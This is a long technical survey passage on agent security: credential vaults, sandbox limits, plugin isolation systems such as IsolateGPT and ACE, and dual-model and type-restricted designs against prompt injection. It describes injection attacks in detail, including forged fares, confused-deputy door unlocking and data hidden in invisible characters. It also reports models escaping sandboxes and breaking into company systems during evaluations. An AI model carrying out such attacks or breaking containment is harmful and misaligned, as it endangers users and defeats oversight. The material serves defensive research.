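Putting the whole agent in one container can expose its credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this problem in the first version of Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks for customers. A single container held the harness, the session record, the credentials and the code the model wrote. An attacker who influenced the model only needed to make it read its own environment, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without restrictions.

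Narrower tokens would have reduced the damage, but Anthropic did not want to rely on a guess about what an increasingly capable model could do with a limited token. It moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach and split the rest of the system into parts:

- The *session* is a log of everything that has happened. The harness can add to it but not rewrite it.
- The harness now runs outside the sandbox.
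- The sandbox runs code and edits files. The harness treats it like any other tool: a name and an input go in, and text comes back.
- A *vault* stores the credentials for outside services.

Suppose a customer's agent has to analyse some data and file the result in an issue tracker. The model requests to run a program, and the harness starts a sandbox and runs the program there. The model then requests a call to the issue tracker's MCP server, and this request goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the tracker's credential from the vault and makes the call. Neither the program in the sandbox nor the harness receives that credential.

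Code repositories need a different arrangement because programs in the sandbox have to exchange files with them directly. When a sandbox starts, Managed Agents uses the repository's token to fetch a copy and set up the connection, and the agent never handles the token. The web version of Claude Code uses a proxy instead. Software in the sandbox has only a limited credential, and the proxy attaches the real token only after checking what the software is trying to do, for example whether it is uploading to the permitted branch.

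The separation made the service faster. Previously, every session waited for a container, even if it never ran any code. Now the harness starts a container only when the model requests one. The median wait for the model's first output fell by about 60%, and the wait at the 95th percentile fell by more than 90%. Failures also do less harm. If a sandbox crashes, the model receives an error and can request a new sandbox. If the harness crashes, a new one resumes from the log.

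Customers can now run the sandbox on their own systems while Anthropic still runs the agent loop, according to VentureBeat. This keeps customers' files inside their own infrastructure.

Anthropic's account gives no results from attacks on the new design. The structure supports only the limited conclusion that code in the sandbox cannot steal a credential that the sandbox does not contain. As with any hidden token, a policy still has to govern how the credential is used.

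Anthropic gave up some security in Claude Cowork by moving the loop outside the virtual machine. In the first version, the loop ran inside along with everything else. No component outside could grant an exception, so neither an injected prompt nor a tired user could get a command to run unprotected. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether. Anthropic moved the loop out so that the model could still respond and help with the fault. It judged the loss of security minimal because the code still runs inside. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some have to work with other programs on the user's machine. Those servers now carry the same risk as any other software the user installs.

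Isolation also makes the agent harder to monitor. The monitoring software that companies often run on employees' computers cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### What a sandbox cannot do

A sandbox limits which resources a program can reach but not what it does with them. An agent with permission to edit a project can delete it, and the chart program can draw a false chart from correct data. A sandbox also doesn't restrict tools that run outside it. If the hostile invitation leads the schedule assistant to email private data to the outsider, a sandbox around the Python program won't stop the email, because it goes through the mail tool.

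A sandbox also does not protect outside programs that trust its output. If a developer runs the agent's code on her own machine, the code has all her permissions. It may even run without her intending it, because many development tools automatically load settings and scripts from the project folder. An agent confined to that folder could change one of these files, and a program outside the sandbox could then act on the change.

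Claude Code's sandbox therefore refuses writes to a list of such files, even in folders where everything else is writable. The list includes the program's own settings, the shell's start-up files and scripts that run automatically when a developer uses version control. No permission rule can exempt a file on the list, though a user can switch off file restrictions completely. The list can't protect programs that its developers didn't think of. Some commands can't work inside the sandbox, and users may choose to run them outside it. If such a command depends on a file in the project folder, the model can change what the command does by editing that file.

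The timing of a consent check can leave a similar gap. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Someone who downloaded a stranger's project to review it could have run the stranger's code just by opening the project. Anthropic fixed each flaw by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading the project's configuration.

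Everything the model requests inside a sandbox runs with the same permissions, whether the user, a stranger's web page or a downloaded skill prompted it. Li and colleagues compare agents with operating systems, which give ordinary programs fewer privileges than the kernel. They argue that a sandbox narrows what the agent as a whole can do "but adds no protection inside it". Running each plugin in its own process would divide some of the shared permissions.

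### The objection that capable models will escape

Sandboxes were developed when the confined program was usually ordinary software or malicious code written in advance. Agents can study their surroundings, try something, read the error and try again, so some security specialists doubt that sandboxes will keep containing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this objection to the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote about it in September 2026. A month earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had published a post, *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, which *Airlock* (2026) cites.

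Events in 2026 strengthened the objection. In July, models in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into systems at OpenAI itself and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this mainly to a failure of complete mediation in a service that the sandboxes shared. In four cybersecurity tests that Anthropic has disclosed, Claude models gained access to real systems because the tests lacked defence in depth, with only one misconfigured layer between the models and the internet. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, also reports a flaw in the network filter of a widely used commercial sandbox.

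OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that, without proper safeguards, its models can now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach a similar level soon. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. No outside attacker directed the models in either company's tests. Designers can therefore no longer assume that a breakout requires a skilled attacker, because the model inside the sandbox may already have the necessary skill.

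*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that such failures show that the boundaries were incomplete, and do not prove that containment is impossible. If a sandbox has no internet connection but can use a service that does, the service is part of the boundary, even if its designers didn't intend it to be. It belongs in the trusted computing base and has to enforce the same policy. It also has to withstand attacks from the model, just as a kernel has to handle any system call from a hostile program. If separate sandboxes can all write to the service, it also connects them to one another.

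Both companies have changed their practices accordingly. OpenAI says its new network controls are meant to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to gain internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that organisations testing the company's models with reduced safeguards should verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation and keep API keys outside it. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

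There is some evidence that well-built boundaries hold. Across its products, Anthropic found that widely used components such as gVisor and virtual machine monitors had been dependable, while the parts it had written itself had failed. It also reviewed recent internal evaluations that ran in its own sandbox tools. Models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but the review found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources or compromising an outside system. Both findings are Anthropic's account of its own systems, and the review relied on automated monitors that may have missed something. As Anderson's panel argued in 1972, failed attempts to break in do not prove that a system is secure.

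The model's behaviour also affects how often it tests the sandbox's boundary. The OpenAI evaluation ran without many of the safeguards in customers' sessions. In a later test built around the same set of tasks, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt. This does not answer the objection, which concerns a model that does try to escape.

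The reply does not prove the hardest part, which is that a shared service inside the trusted boundary can be made secure. Putting the service there only identifies it as something that has to be secure. Many such services are large, general-purpose programs, whereas a trusted computing base should be small enough to inspect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that building and validating a complete boundary is difficult, particularly around services of this kind. Its argument is also hard to refute by example, because after any escape someone can point to a principle that the designers failed to apply. A useful system that was built to these principles throughout and withstood prolonged attack by the most capable models would be stronger evidence, but the paper does not present one.

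## Isolating plugins from one another

Suppose a user has installed plugins from two ride companies, Metro Hail and Quick Ride, and wants her assistant to find the lower fare. The harness puts both plugins' descriptions, and later both fares, into one context. If Quick Ride's description includes an instruction to add $10 to every Metro Hail fare, the user may see a false comparison and book the more expensive ride.

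Sandboxing each plugin's code would not prevent this, because Quick Ride's code never interacts with Metro Hail's. The two plugins interact only through text in the model's context. In *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) tried the example on VanillaGPT, an ordinary assistant they built for comparison, and the model added the $10. Their team included the researchers behind the ChatGPT plugin study.

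### Plugins that share a context

Plugins can interfere with one another even when all their developers are honest. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, a user booked a doctor's appointment through a medical plugin and mentioned recent heart surgery, high blood pressure and asthma. The user then booked a flight. The travel plugin's description requested personal information without specifying which, so the model sent the travel plugin the medical details as well.

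Instructions from different plugins can also conflict. The researchers installed a plugin for writing fiction, which told the model to be imaginative, alongside a symptom checker, which told it to be factual. When the user reported fatigue and pain, the reply mixed a story with a diagnosis.

The shared context also lets plugins work together. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) describes a user who finds a flight with one plugin and then has the assistant add the departure to her calendar with another, which the model can do because the flight details are already in the conversation. OpenAI's current plugins, called ChatGPT Apps, work this way, and their number grew from 122 in December 2025 to 888 by early May 2026. Wang and colleagues found that text from one app could stay in the conversation and change how the model later used another. In one demonstration, this made the model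 search for hotels in the wrong city.

MCP has the same weakness, and *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) measured how stricter separation between servers affects attack success and utility. With no isolation, attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time and the utility score was 94.2%. Blocking all flows between servers cut attack success to 8.7%, but utility fell to 61.8%. Asking the user to approve each flow gave an attack success rate of 31.7% and a utility score of 87.4%.

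Agents that people run on their own computers isolate their tools no better. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examines OpenClaw and three similar open-source agents. Some sandbox their tools, but none isolates one tool's context from another's. The paper contrasts this with a script that runs several ordinary programs in turn. Those programs cannot read each other's memory and can exchange data only through explicit channels such as files.

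### The example of browsers and phones

Web browsers faced this problem when websites grew from documents into programs. A browser may have a bank's site and a stranger's site open at once. Browsers first relied on the *same-origin policy*, a rule that stops one site's code from reading another site's data. When such rules weren't enough, developers added sandboxes and ran different sites in separate processes, as Chrome does with its Site Isolation feature.

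On a traditional desktop computer, every program runs with all the user's privileges. Phone operating systems isolate each app and let apps exchange data only through defined channels. According to Wang and colleagues, established platforms from Multics in the 1960s to Android and iOS built this kind of isolation before admitting outside programs, but ChatGPT Apps did not.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons why developers cannot simply copy the phone design. Phone apps communicate through precise interfaces, while plugins communicate in ordinary language, which is much harder to check. Plugins also depend more on outside information and on each other. A travel plugin may need the user's name and earlier messages, as well as help from a calendar plugin, so it would be of little use if it were completely isolated.

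### How IsolateGPT works

IsolateGPT has a central *hub* and a separate *spoke* for each plugin. Each spoke runs in its own process with its own model and memory. The hub keeps a record of the whole conversation and uses a model to choose plugins. The hub and the spokes each have an *operator*, which is ordinary code. Only operators exchange messages, so one spoke's model cannot write directly to another spoke's model.

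Suppose the user wants to email a colleague a report from her cloud drive:

1. The hub's operator receives the request. The hub's model picks the email plugin for the task and the drive plugin to assist it.
2. The hub collects any data the email plugin needs, such as the colleague's address. With the user's permission, it passes the data and the request to the email spoke.
3. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a file. Its operator requests a function from the hub, in this case file retrieval, without naming a plugin.
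4. The hub finds a plugin with that function and returns the format for a request and for the expected response. It does not reveal the plugin's name.
5. The email spoke sends its request in that format. If the user agrees, the hub relays it to the drive spoke, whose operator checks the format before the model there reads it.
6. The file comes back by the same route, again with the user's permission. The email spoke then needs her consent to send the message.

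The hub checks each request between spokes against its plan for the task. If the plan did not include that exchange, the permission dialog shows a warning. Users can allow an exchange once, for a session or permanently, but they cannot permanently allow irreversible actions such as sending email or buying something.

The fare comparison is simpler because neither ride plugin needs the other's data. Each plugin finds its fare in its own spoke, and another spoke, with a model but no plugin, compares the fares. When Wu and colleagues ran the example this way, Quick Ride's instruction to add $10 had no effect outside its own spoke.

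IsolateGPT aims only to stop an attack from spreading between plugins, so a malicious email can still take over the email spoke that reads it. In a test of such an attack, VanillaGPT sent a private document from the user's drive to the attacker and then deleted the evidence. In IsolateGPT, the email spoke could not reach the drive without the user's permission. However, an attacker who wants only the user's mail does not need to leave the email spoke, where the only obstacle is the confirmation before sending.

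### How IsolateGPT performed in tests

Wu and colleagues based their security test on the *InjecAgent* benchmark (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 hostile instructions, giving 1,054 cases. Each request makes the agent fetch text that an outsider could have written, such as a product review. Each hostile instruction is meant to make the agent either cause direct harm, for example by unlocking a door, or steal data and email it out. The tools are simulated, and an attack counts as a success if the agent calls the tools the attacker wanted.

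When Zhan and colleagues published the benchmark, 24% of the attacks succeeded against an agent based on GPT-4, or 47% when a fixed sentence reinforced the hostile instruction. Today's models are much more resistant. The wording of the attacks also never adapts to a defence, so a good score is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

To test IsolateGPT, Wu and colleagues used the reinforced version and added 544 cases that target data stored by the assistant itself, for a total of 1,598. Against VanillaGPT, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission dialog, and all of those dialogs carried a warning. No attack could succeed unless the user agreed.

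Wu and colleagues assume that users who see a warning will refuse, although few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. IsolateGPT's explicit warnings might work better, but Wu and colleagues did not test them on people.

They also compared the two systems on 103 ordinary requests.

| Type of request | Number | Correct final answers, both systems | Average time, VanillaGPT | Average time, IsolateGPT |
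|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plugin | 42 | Scored by text similarity | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One plugin | 20 | 100% | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several plugins | 20 | 100% | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Plugins that cooperate | 21 | 95% | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

On the requests that needed no plugin, VanillaGPT had a similarity score of 0.71 and IsolateGPT 0.70. Isolation therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, on these tasks.

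IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the time taken by 75.73% of the requests. The 42 requests without a plugin raised that share considerably, since requests that involved several plugins took about twice as long. In a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. The software approved every permission request automatically, so the times exclude any delay while a user decides. But every spoke started from scratch, and Wu and colleagues expect the overhead to shrink when spokes stay running between requests.

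The tasks were also easy. In the test with several plugins, each plugin types one letter of the alphabet, and the assistant has to spell out a word. Ji and colleagues later tested IsolateGPT on more realistic tasks from the API-Bank benchmark. On tasks with two tools, correctness fell from 79.27% for an unprotected agent to 37.32% for IsolateGPT, which also flagged 18.31% of these legitimate tasks as attacks. They were comparing IsolateGPT with their own system, SEAgent, and had rewritten the benchmark's conversations as single requests, which may have affected the scores. Still, the drop is large enough to cast doubt on the claim that isolation leaves functionality intact.

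None of InjecAgent's original attacks succeeded against IsolateGPT. But when Ji and colleagues put hostile text into a document collection that the hub consulted, 43% to 55% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm. Isolating the spokes from one another did not help, because the hostile text had reached the model that directs them.

### Trust in plugin descriptions and results

The hub is also the target of criticism from Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*. Its planning model reads the description of every available plugin and takes it at face value. Results from the spokes then go to a model in the hub that decides what to do next. A plugin's developer can therefore influence the hub before the plugin runs and again after it returns a result. Li and colleagues demonstrated three classes of attack on the fare comparison:

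- **Disrupting the task:** one plugin's result makes the hub stop early, so the user never receives the other plugin's fare.
- **Hijacking the execution:** one plugin's result makes the hub misreport what another plugin returned.
- **Manipulating the plan:** one plugin's description makes the hub leave a competitor out.

Li and colleagues' hijacking attack produced the same inflated Metro Hail fare that Wu and colleagues had reported preventing. In Wu and colleagues' test, the hostile text was among Quick Ride's own instructions, which stayed in its spoke. Li and colleagues instead had Quick Ride return the text as its result, which a spoke must send out to be useful.

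Costa and colleagues assume that descriptions can be trusted, as is common in this field. Wu and colleagues rely on someone having reviewed each plugin before publication. Wang and colleagues doubt that review is enough, because a plugin's text can change after approval. Some of ClawHub's malicious skills posed as wallet, trading and productivity tools. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) argues that the surrounding system should hold every plugin to its declared interface and documented behaviour. The model cannot do this itself for a skill that includes a script. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the script's source code never enters the context, so the model sees only the output.

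The results that plugins return are harder to deal with than their descriptions. Wang and colleagues sketch an ideal version of ChatGPT Apps in which each app has a separate context, and conclude that even this would leak. The core of a phone's operating system can check who sent a message and whether they had permission, then deliver it without interpreting the contents, but a model has to read a message to check it, so it has the same weakness as any other guard model.

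### ACE: planning before looking at the plugins

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping plugin results away from the models that plan. Their system, Abstract-Concrete-Execute (ACE), is named after its three phases.

1. **Abstract plan.** A model receives the user's request but no information about the installed plugins. It invents the plugins it would need, giving each a name, a description and typed inputs and outputs. It then writes a short program that uses them, in a restricted form of Python. For the fare comparison, it could invent a fare estimator and write a program that runs every installed plugin of that kind.
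2. **Concrete plan.** ACE matches the invented plugins to installed ones. It first makes a shortlist of those with similar descriptions, and a second model then judges whether each one fits. This model considers one installed plugin at a time, so Quick Ride's description has no chance to argue against Metro Hail. If several plans would work, ACE prefers one that needs fewer privileges. Before anything runs, a *static check* traces how data would move through the program, using labels for its sensitivity. For example, it rejects a plan that would send bank details through an email plugin cleared only for personal information.
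3. **Execution.** Each plugin runs in its own container with only the access it needs. The plan runs in another container and cannot call plugins directly. A trusted program called the orchestrator starts the plugins, checks that their inputs and outputs have the declared types, and carries data between them.

If Quick Ride returns an instruction where the plan expects a fare, ACE treats it as data and does not pass it to any planning model. The plan is already fixed, so the instruction cannot add or remove steps.

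ACE blocked all 1,054 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark with every model tested, and Li and colleagues' own three attacks also failed. This is expected from the design, since no model reads the hostile text in a result. However, the benchmark measures only whether the attacker's tools ran. Quick Ride could still return a false fare, which would pass the type check.

The design makes ACE less useful. With the best pair of models, it completed 75.2% of tasks. It found the right plugin 82.1% of the time, and 91.7% of those attempts ran correctly. When one model did both kinds of planning, ACE completed between 47.2% and 67.8% of tasks. In one failure, the request was "Find my future flight." The planning model invented a tool for finding new flights, but the installed plugin looked up existing reservations, so ACE found no match. A model that could read the plugin's description would probably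 have understood what the user meant.

InjecAgent contains only 17 different user requests, so the 75.2% figure may not carry over to other tasks. Li and colleagues also give no score for an unprotected agent on the same measure, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures the security design caused. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a more general limitation, that such architectures cannot express tasks whose steps must depend on untrusted data.

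ACE's guarantees also depend on several assumptions:

- The user has to label the sensitivity of every source of information, including her own request. The static check will not detect a leak of data that she forgot to label.
- ACE handles one request at a time. A user who had seen the two fares could not simply reply that she wanted the cheaper ride.
- Li and colleagues do not consider plugins that break out of their containers, or *side channels*, which reveal information through indirect signs such as timing.

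Plugin descriptions also keep some influence, because the matching model still has to read them. A dishonest description might get a plugin included in a plan where it does not belong, though it could not get a competing plugin excluded.

### Agents that pass messages to one another

Some systems divide a job among several agents, each with its own model, context and tools. Separate contexts protect each agent's data, but the agents still have to exchange messages. An agent that receives a message may use its permissions on behalf of a sender that lacks them.

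Ji and colleagues demonstrated a confused deputy attack in a simulated smart home. The user installs a web-browsing agent from an outside developer. Before each search, the agent follows hidden instructions to request that the front door be unlocked. It has no access to the lock, but it sends the request to all the other agents, and the lock agent, which the user trusts, acts as the confused deputy and unlocks the door.

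Ji and colleagues got the same result even when the browsing agent was honest but read a web page that contained the instruction. Their attacks also worked on a system in which agents message one another individually, so the fault was not limited to broadcasting.

SEAgent tracks messages between agents as well as tool calls, so it can trace the request back to the browsing agent before the lock agent opens the door. One of its rules forbids calling any tool of more than low sensitivity if the path to the call includes an unverified agent, so the door stays locked however persuasive the message was. However, the rule would also block a request that the user really had made through the browsing agent. SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommended denying access by default.

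There is less evidence for this defence than for SEAgent's protection of single agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents, so they relied on the smart-home case. They also measured SEAgent's speed and task success on a benchmark with up to nine cooperating agents, but they switched off its security rules, so the test could not show how often the rules would interrupt legitimate cooperation.

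## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text

The smart-home attack worked because the lock agent both read a stranger's request and had permission to open the door. A designer can give these two roles to separate models, so that the one that reads a stranger's words has no tools and the one with the tools never sees those words.

Willison proposed this in April 2023 under the name *dual LLM* pattern (LLM stands for large language model). An assistant built this way has three parts:

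- The *privileged model* is the planner. It takes requests from the user and can call tools.
- The *quarantined model* reads emails, web pages and other outside text. It has no tools, and the designer assumes that an attacker could take control of it at any time.
- The *controller* is ordinary software that runs the tools, starts the quarantined model and stores the results.

The planner has to use results without reading them. The controller therefore stores each result under a name and gives the planner only the name. Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email:

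1. The controller passes her request to the planner.
2. The planner requests the latest email, to be stored as `VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it. The planner learns only that `VAR1` now exists.
4. The planner requests a summary of `VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
5. The controller stores the summary as `VAR2` and tells the planner that it is ready.
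6. The planner requests that the user see `VAR2`, and the controller displays it.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's mail, the quarantined model may write a deletion request at step 4 instead of a summary. The controller stores that output as text, so the user sees the request where the summary should be, and no mail is deleted.

The protection depends on never letting the quarantined model's free text reach the planner. Passing the text through more models does not help, because hostile text can make each model repeat it to the next. Willison makes an exception when the quarantined model only has to sort text into fixed categories, because the controller can then check that the answer is exactly one of them before passing it on.

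Some developers use the name for a looser design. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, the quarantined model summarises each tool result and the planner reads the summary. The quarantined model has instructions to leave out links and anything that resembles a command. But the attacker's text reaches this model first, so the design relies on it to resist the attack, and Willison's rule was meant to avoid that reliance.

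Even the strict version can still be attacked. It treats everything the user types as trusted, including text she has pasted from elsewhere. An attacker can also use the summary of an email to manipulate the user, for example by persuading her to copy private data onto the attacker's website. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the planner would undo the protection.

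### Six design patterns

Two years later, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included the dual-model design in a set of six patterns. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Each pattern does this by limiting the tasks the agent can perform.

**Action selector.** The developer writes a list of permitted actions, and the model only chooses among them. It never sees the results. A shop's chatbot, for example, could send a customer a link to her last order or direct her to the password settings. Hostile text in the order records has no effect because the model does not read those records. The customer's message can still lead the model to choose the wrong action, but only one on the list. The agent cannot do tasks that require reading what an action returns, such as finding the tax documents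 in a folder of badly named files.

In the **plan-then-execute** pattern, the model writes a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. It then uses the results of those calls to fill in any arguments the plan left open. Hostile text can influence those arguments, but it cannot add a call to the plan. The agent cannot do tasks in which one result determines which tool it needs next.

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a final step combines the answers. For example, if the user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, each model answers only yes or no when asked whether its file is an invoice. Instructions hidden in a file can cause that file to be sent to accounts, but they cannot affect how the agent treats any other file. The combining step can be ordinary code, or a model with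 tools if the answers are too restricted to contain an instruction. The pattern does not suit tasks that require reading several documents together, such as finding contradictions between two contracts.

In the dual-model design, the planner can choose each step as it goes, because only the rule about what it may read is fixed in advance. Hostile text can still change what the variables contain. Suppose the planner has the quarantined model find an email address in a document, then sends a message to the address in the variable. The document's author can supply a different address, and the planner cannot detect the change. The design also cannot handle tasks in which the planner must understand the text to choose its next step.

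In the **code-then-execute** pattern, the model writes a complete program before any outside text arrives. The program can call tools, and it can call quarantined models to process text. Because it can contain loops and conditions, it can handle cases that a simple list of calls cannot, such as sending an email to each person on a list of unknown length. Hostile text can change the values in the program and which of its existing branches runs, but it cannot make the agent carry out steps that the program does not already contain. The published example is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Willison describes as an improved version of the dual-model design in which the planner writes code in a restricted language. ACE's abstract plans also fix a program in advance.

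**Context minimization** deals with hostile text in the user's own message. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions meant to produce a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then removes the customer's message from the context before the model writes its answer. The message can still affect the query. In a chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets, a user could steer the search away from the warnings. The model also cannot use any details from the message that the query left out.

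Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply these patterns to ten kinds of application, including a résumé screener and a coding assistant. They recommend combining several patterns because no single one is likely to cover every threat.

### Planning the schedule email in advance

The schedule task suits plan then execute. Before the model has read a single calendar entry, it commits to two calls:

```
1. read_calendar   date: today
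2. send_email      recipient: the boss's address
                   body: (to be filled in)
```

The hostile invitation can no longer cause a mailbox search or an email to the outsider, because the plan contains no search and already specifies the recipient.

The model still writes the body of the email after reading the invitation, so the outsider's text can determine what the boss reads. It could give a false meeting time, or replace the schedule with a message in the user's name asking the boss to approve a payment.

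The dual-model design does not fix this. The quarantined model turns the calendar entries into a schedule, the controller stores the schedule as a variable, and the planner requests an email with that variable as the body. The boss receives the same false message even though the planner has read nothing hostile.

The two designs differ more on longer tasks. In plan then execute, the model that fills in the open arguments has read every result so far, so one hostile entry can influence all of those arguments. In the dual-model design, the planner writes the arguments itself unless it uses a variable. It can also continue planning after outside text arrives, because it has not read that text.

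Private data can still leak when the attacker is the legitimate recipient. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks her assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. The plan is to read the email, search the mailbox and send a reply. If the sender is an attacker, hidden text in the email can make the assistant search for something more sensitive and hide it in the reply as invisible characters. The attack needs no calls outside the plan, and the reply goes to the person the user named. A quarantined model that drafts the reply can leak data in the same way if it receives both the hostile email and the private data.

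### Control of the plan and control of the data

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack. These designs prevent *control-flow hijacking*, which makes an agent take actions that are not part of the user's task. They still allow *outcome manipulation*, which changes the result of the task without changing the task itself. If a user wants a watch from a well-known brand, an attacker who hijacks the agent might make it transfer money from her bank account, while a seller who manipulates the outcome might get it to buy an imitation.

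They compare hijacking to an attack that runs arbitrary code on a computer, and outcome manipulation to one that only alters a program's data. A fixed program prevents hijacking. It limits outcome manipulation to what the program already allows, but that may be a lot. Suppose an agent's program approves a proposed code change if a quarantined model classifies it as valid. Hostile text in the proposal can cause the model to do so, and the program then approves the change.

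A fixed plan also protects less when its steps are less precise. Piet and colleagues cite work by Foerster and others on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan may call for a click on a certain button, but a model has to look at the screen to find that button, and a hostile page can mislead it into choosing another without changing the plan. Piet and colleagues therefore want plans to use named functions with known effects, such as adding a product to a basket, instead of clicks.

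*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines mathematically what an injection makes an agent leak beyond what it normally reveals. An assistant whose job includes telling people when the user is free can't meet the usual definition of secrecy, which requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same policy checks but never obeys outside text. The agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to tell apart two possible values of the user's data, they could also tell them apart by interacting with the reference agent.

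Suppose a user has authorised her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains a password reset code is a leak by this definition, because no email would make the reference agent send one. Obtaining her calendar is not a leak, since an ordinary meeting request would have obtained it too.

In Dongol's model of the dual-model design, an injection cannot cause a tool call. It can only corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but the attacker chooses how, and can make the answer depend on anything in the query, including secrets. If the plan sends that answer to someone the attacker can observe, the secret leaks without any unplanned call. A designer therefore has to limit what the quarantined model receives as well as what it can do.

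Dongol also proves that a simpler measure makes every plan relatively secure. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the attacker sees the messages but not their timing. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result. The measure severely limits the agent, which cannot reply to an email if it loses its mail tool on reading it. The definition of relative security does not account for that loss, since the reference agent has the same restriction, and a system that refused every call would count as perfectly secure. The definition also does not cover attacks that cause harm without leaking anything, such as deleting files.

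### Passing only numbers and fixed choices

A planner that can read nothing from outside cannot fix a bug that a stranger has reported, because it would not know what the bug is. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, extend Willison's exception for fixed categories to deal with such tasks. Their quarantined model can pass four types of data to the planner:

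- whole numbers
- decimal numbers
- true or false
- a choice from a list that the developer has written and checked

The model that reads untrusted text can return several values of these types at once, but only in short lists, because a long series of numbers could encode a message. It can pass free text only in variables that the planner cannot read. Jacob and colleagues reason that data of these types cannot contain an instruction, because an instruction needs words.

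Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had suggested a slightly looser interface for coding agents. A quarantined model would turn untrusted documentation into a formal description of functions, with names of no more than 30 characters. Willison questioned whether that limit is short enough, because an attacker might fit a harmful instruction into a function's name. The four data types avoid this problem because they don't let outsiders choose names.

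Jacob and colleagues built three agents to test the idea, each for a task in which the planner needs information from untrusted text.

The **shopping agent** has to find and buy a product that matches a description. Its quarantined model reads each customer review and scores it from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is. The planner sees the number of reviews and the median of each score, so a single hostile review has little effect.

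The **calendar agent** arranges a meeting by email. Its quarantined model converts the other person's messages into a list of time slots from a fixed set. The planner compares these with the user's calendar and decides whether to propose other times. A separate model, which has not read the other person's messages, writes the reply.

The **bug-fixing agent** needs a more elaborate arrangement:

1. The quarantined model reads the bug report and explores a copy of the code. It returns the type of bug and the likely size of the fix, both chosen from fixed lists, and the suspicious sections of code, given as file and line numbers.
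2. Another model, which has not seen the report, uses this information to write three possible plans.
3. A quarantined judge that has read the report compares the plans and returns the number of the best one.
4. The privileged agent follows that plan on a clean copy of the code.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, defended |
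|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents showed no measurable drop in performance. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to bug reports containing details written in ordinary language. They also had to do considerable testing, on 52 bugs set aside for development, to find suitable data types for that agent. A developer would have to repeat such work for each new kind of task.

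The zeros follow from the design, because the injected text never reached the planner. They would probably hold against cleverer attacks of the same kind, but only for text that the designers chose to quarantine. The shopping planner still reads the rest of the product page, which on many sites includes a description by an outside seller. The calendar agent copies the other person's description of the meeting into the user's calendar without the planner reading it. Any other agent that later reads the calendar will have a stranger's text in its context, as in the schedule example.

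False information can also pass through the permitted types. A dishonest bug report can direct the agent to the wrong lines of code, and a dishonest review can get a score of 10. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their definition of prompt injection but acknowledge that it can make the agent less useful.

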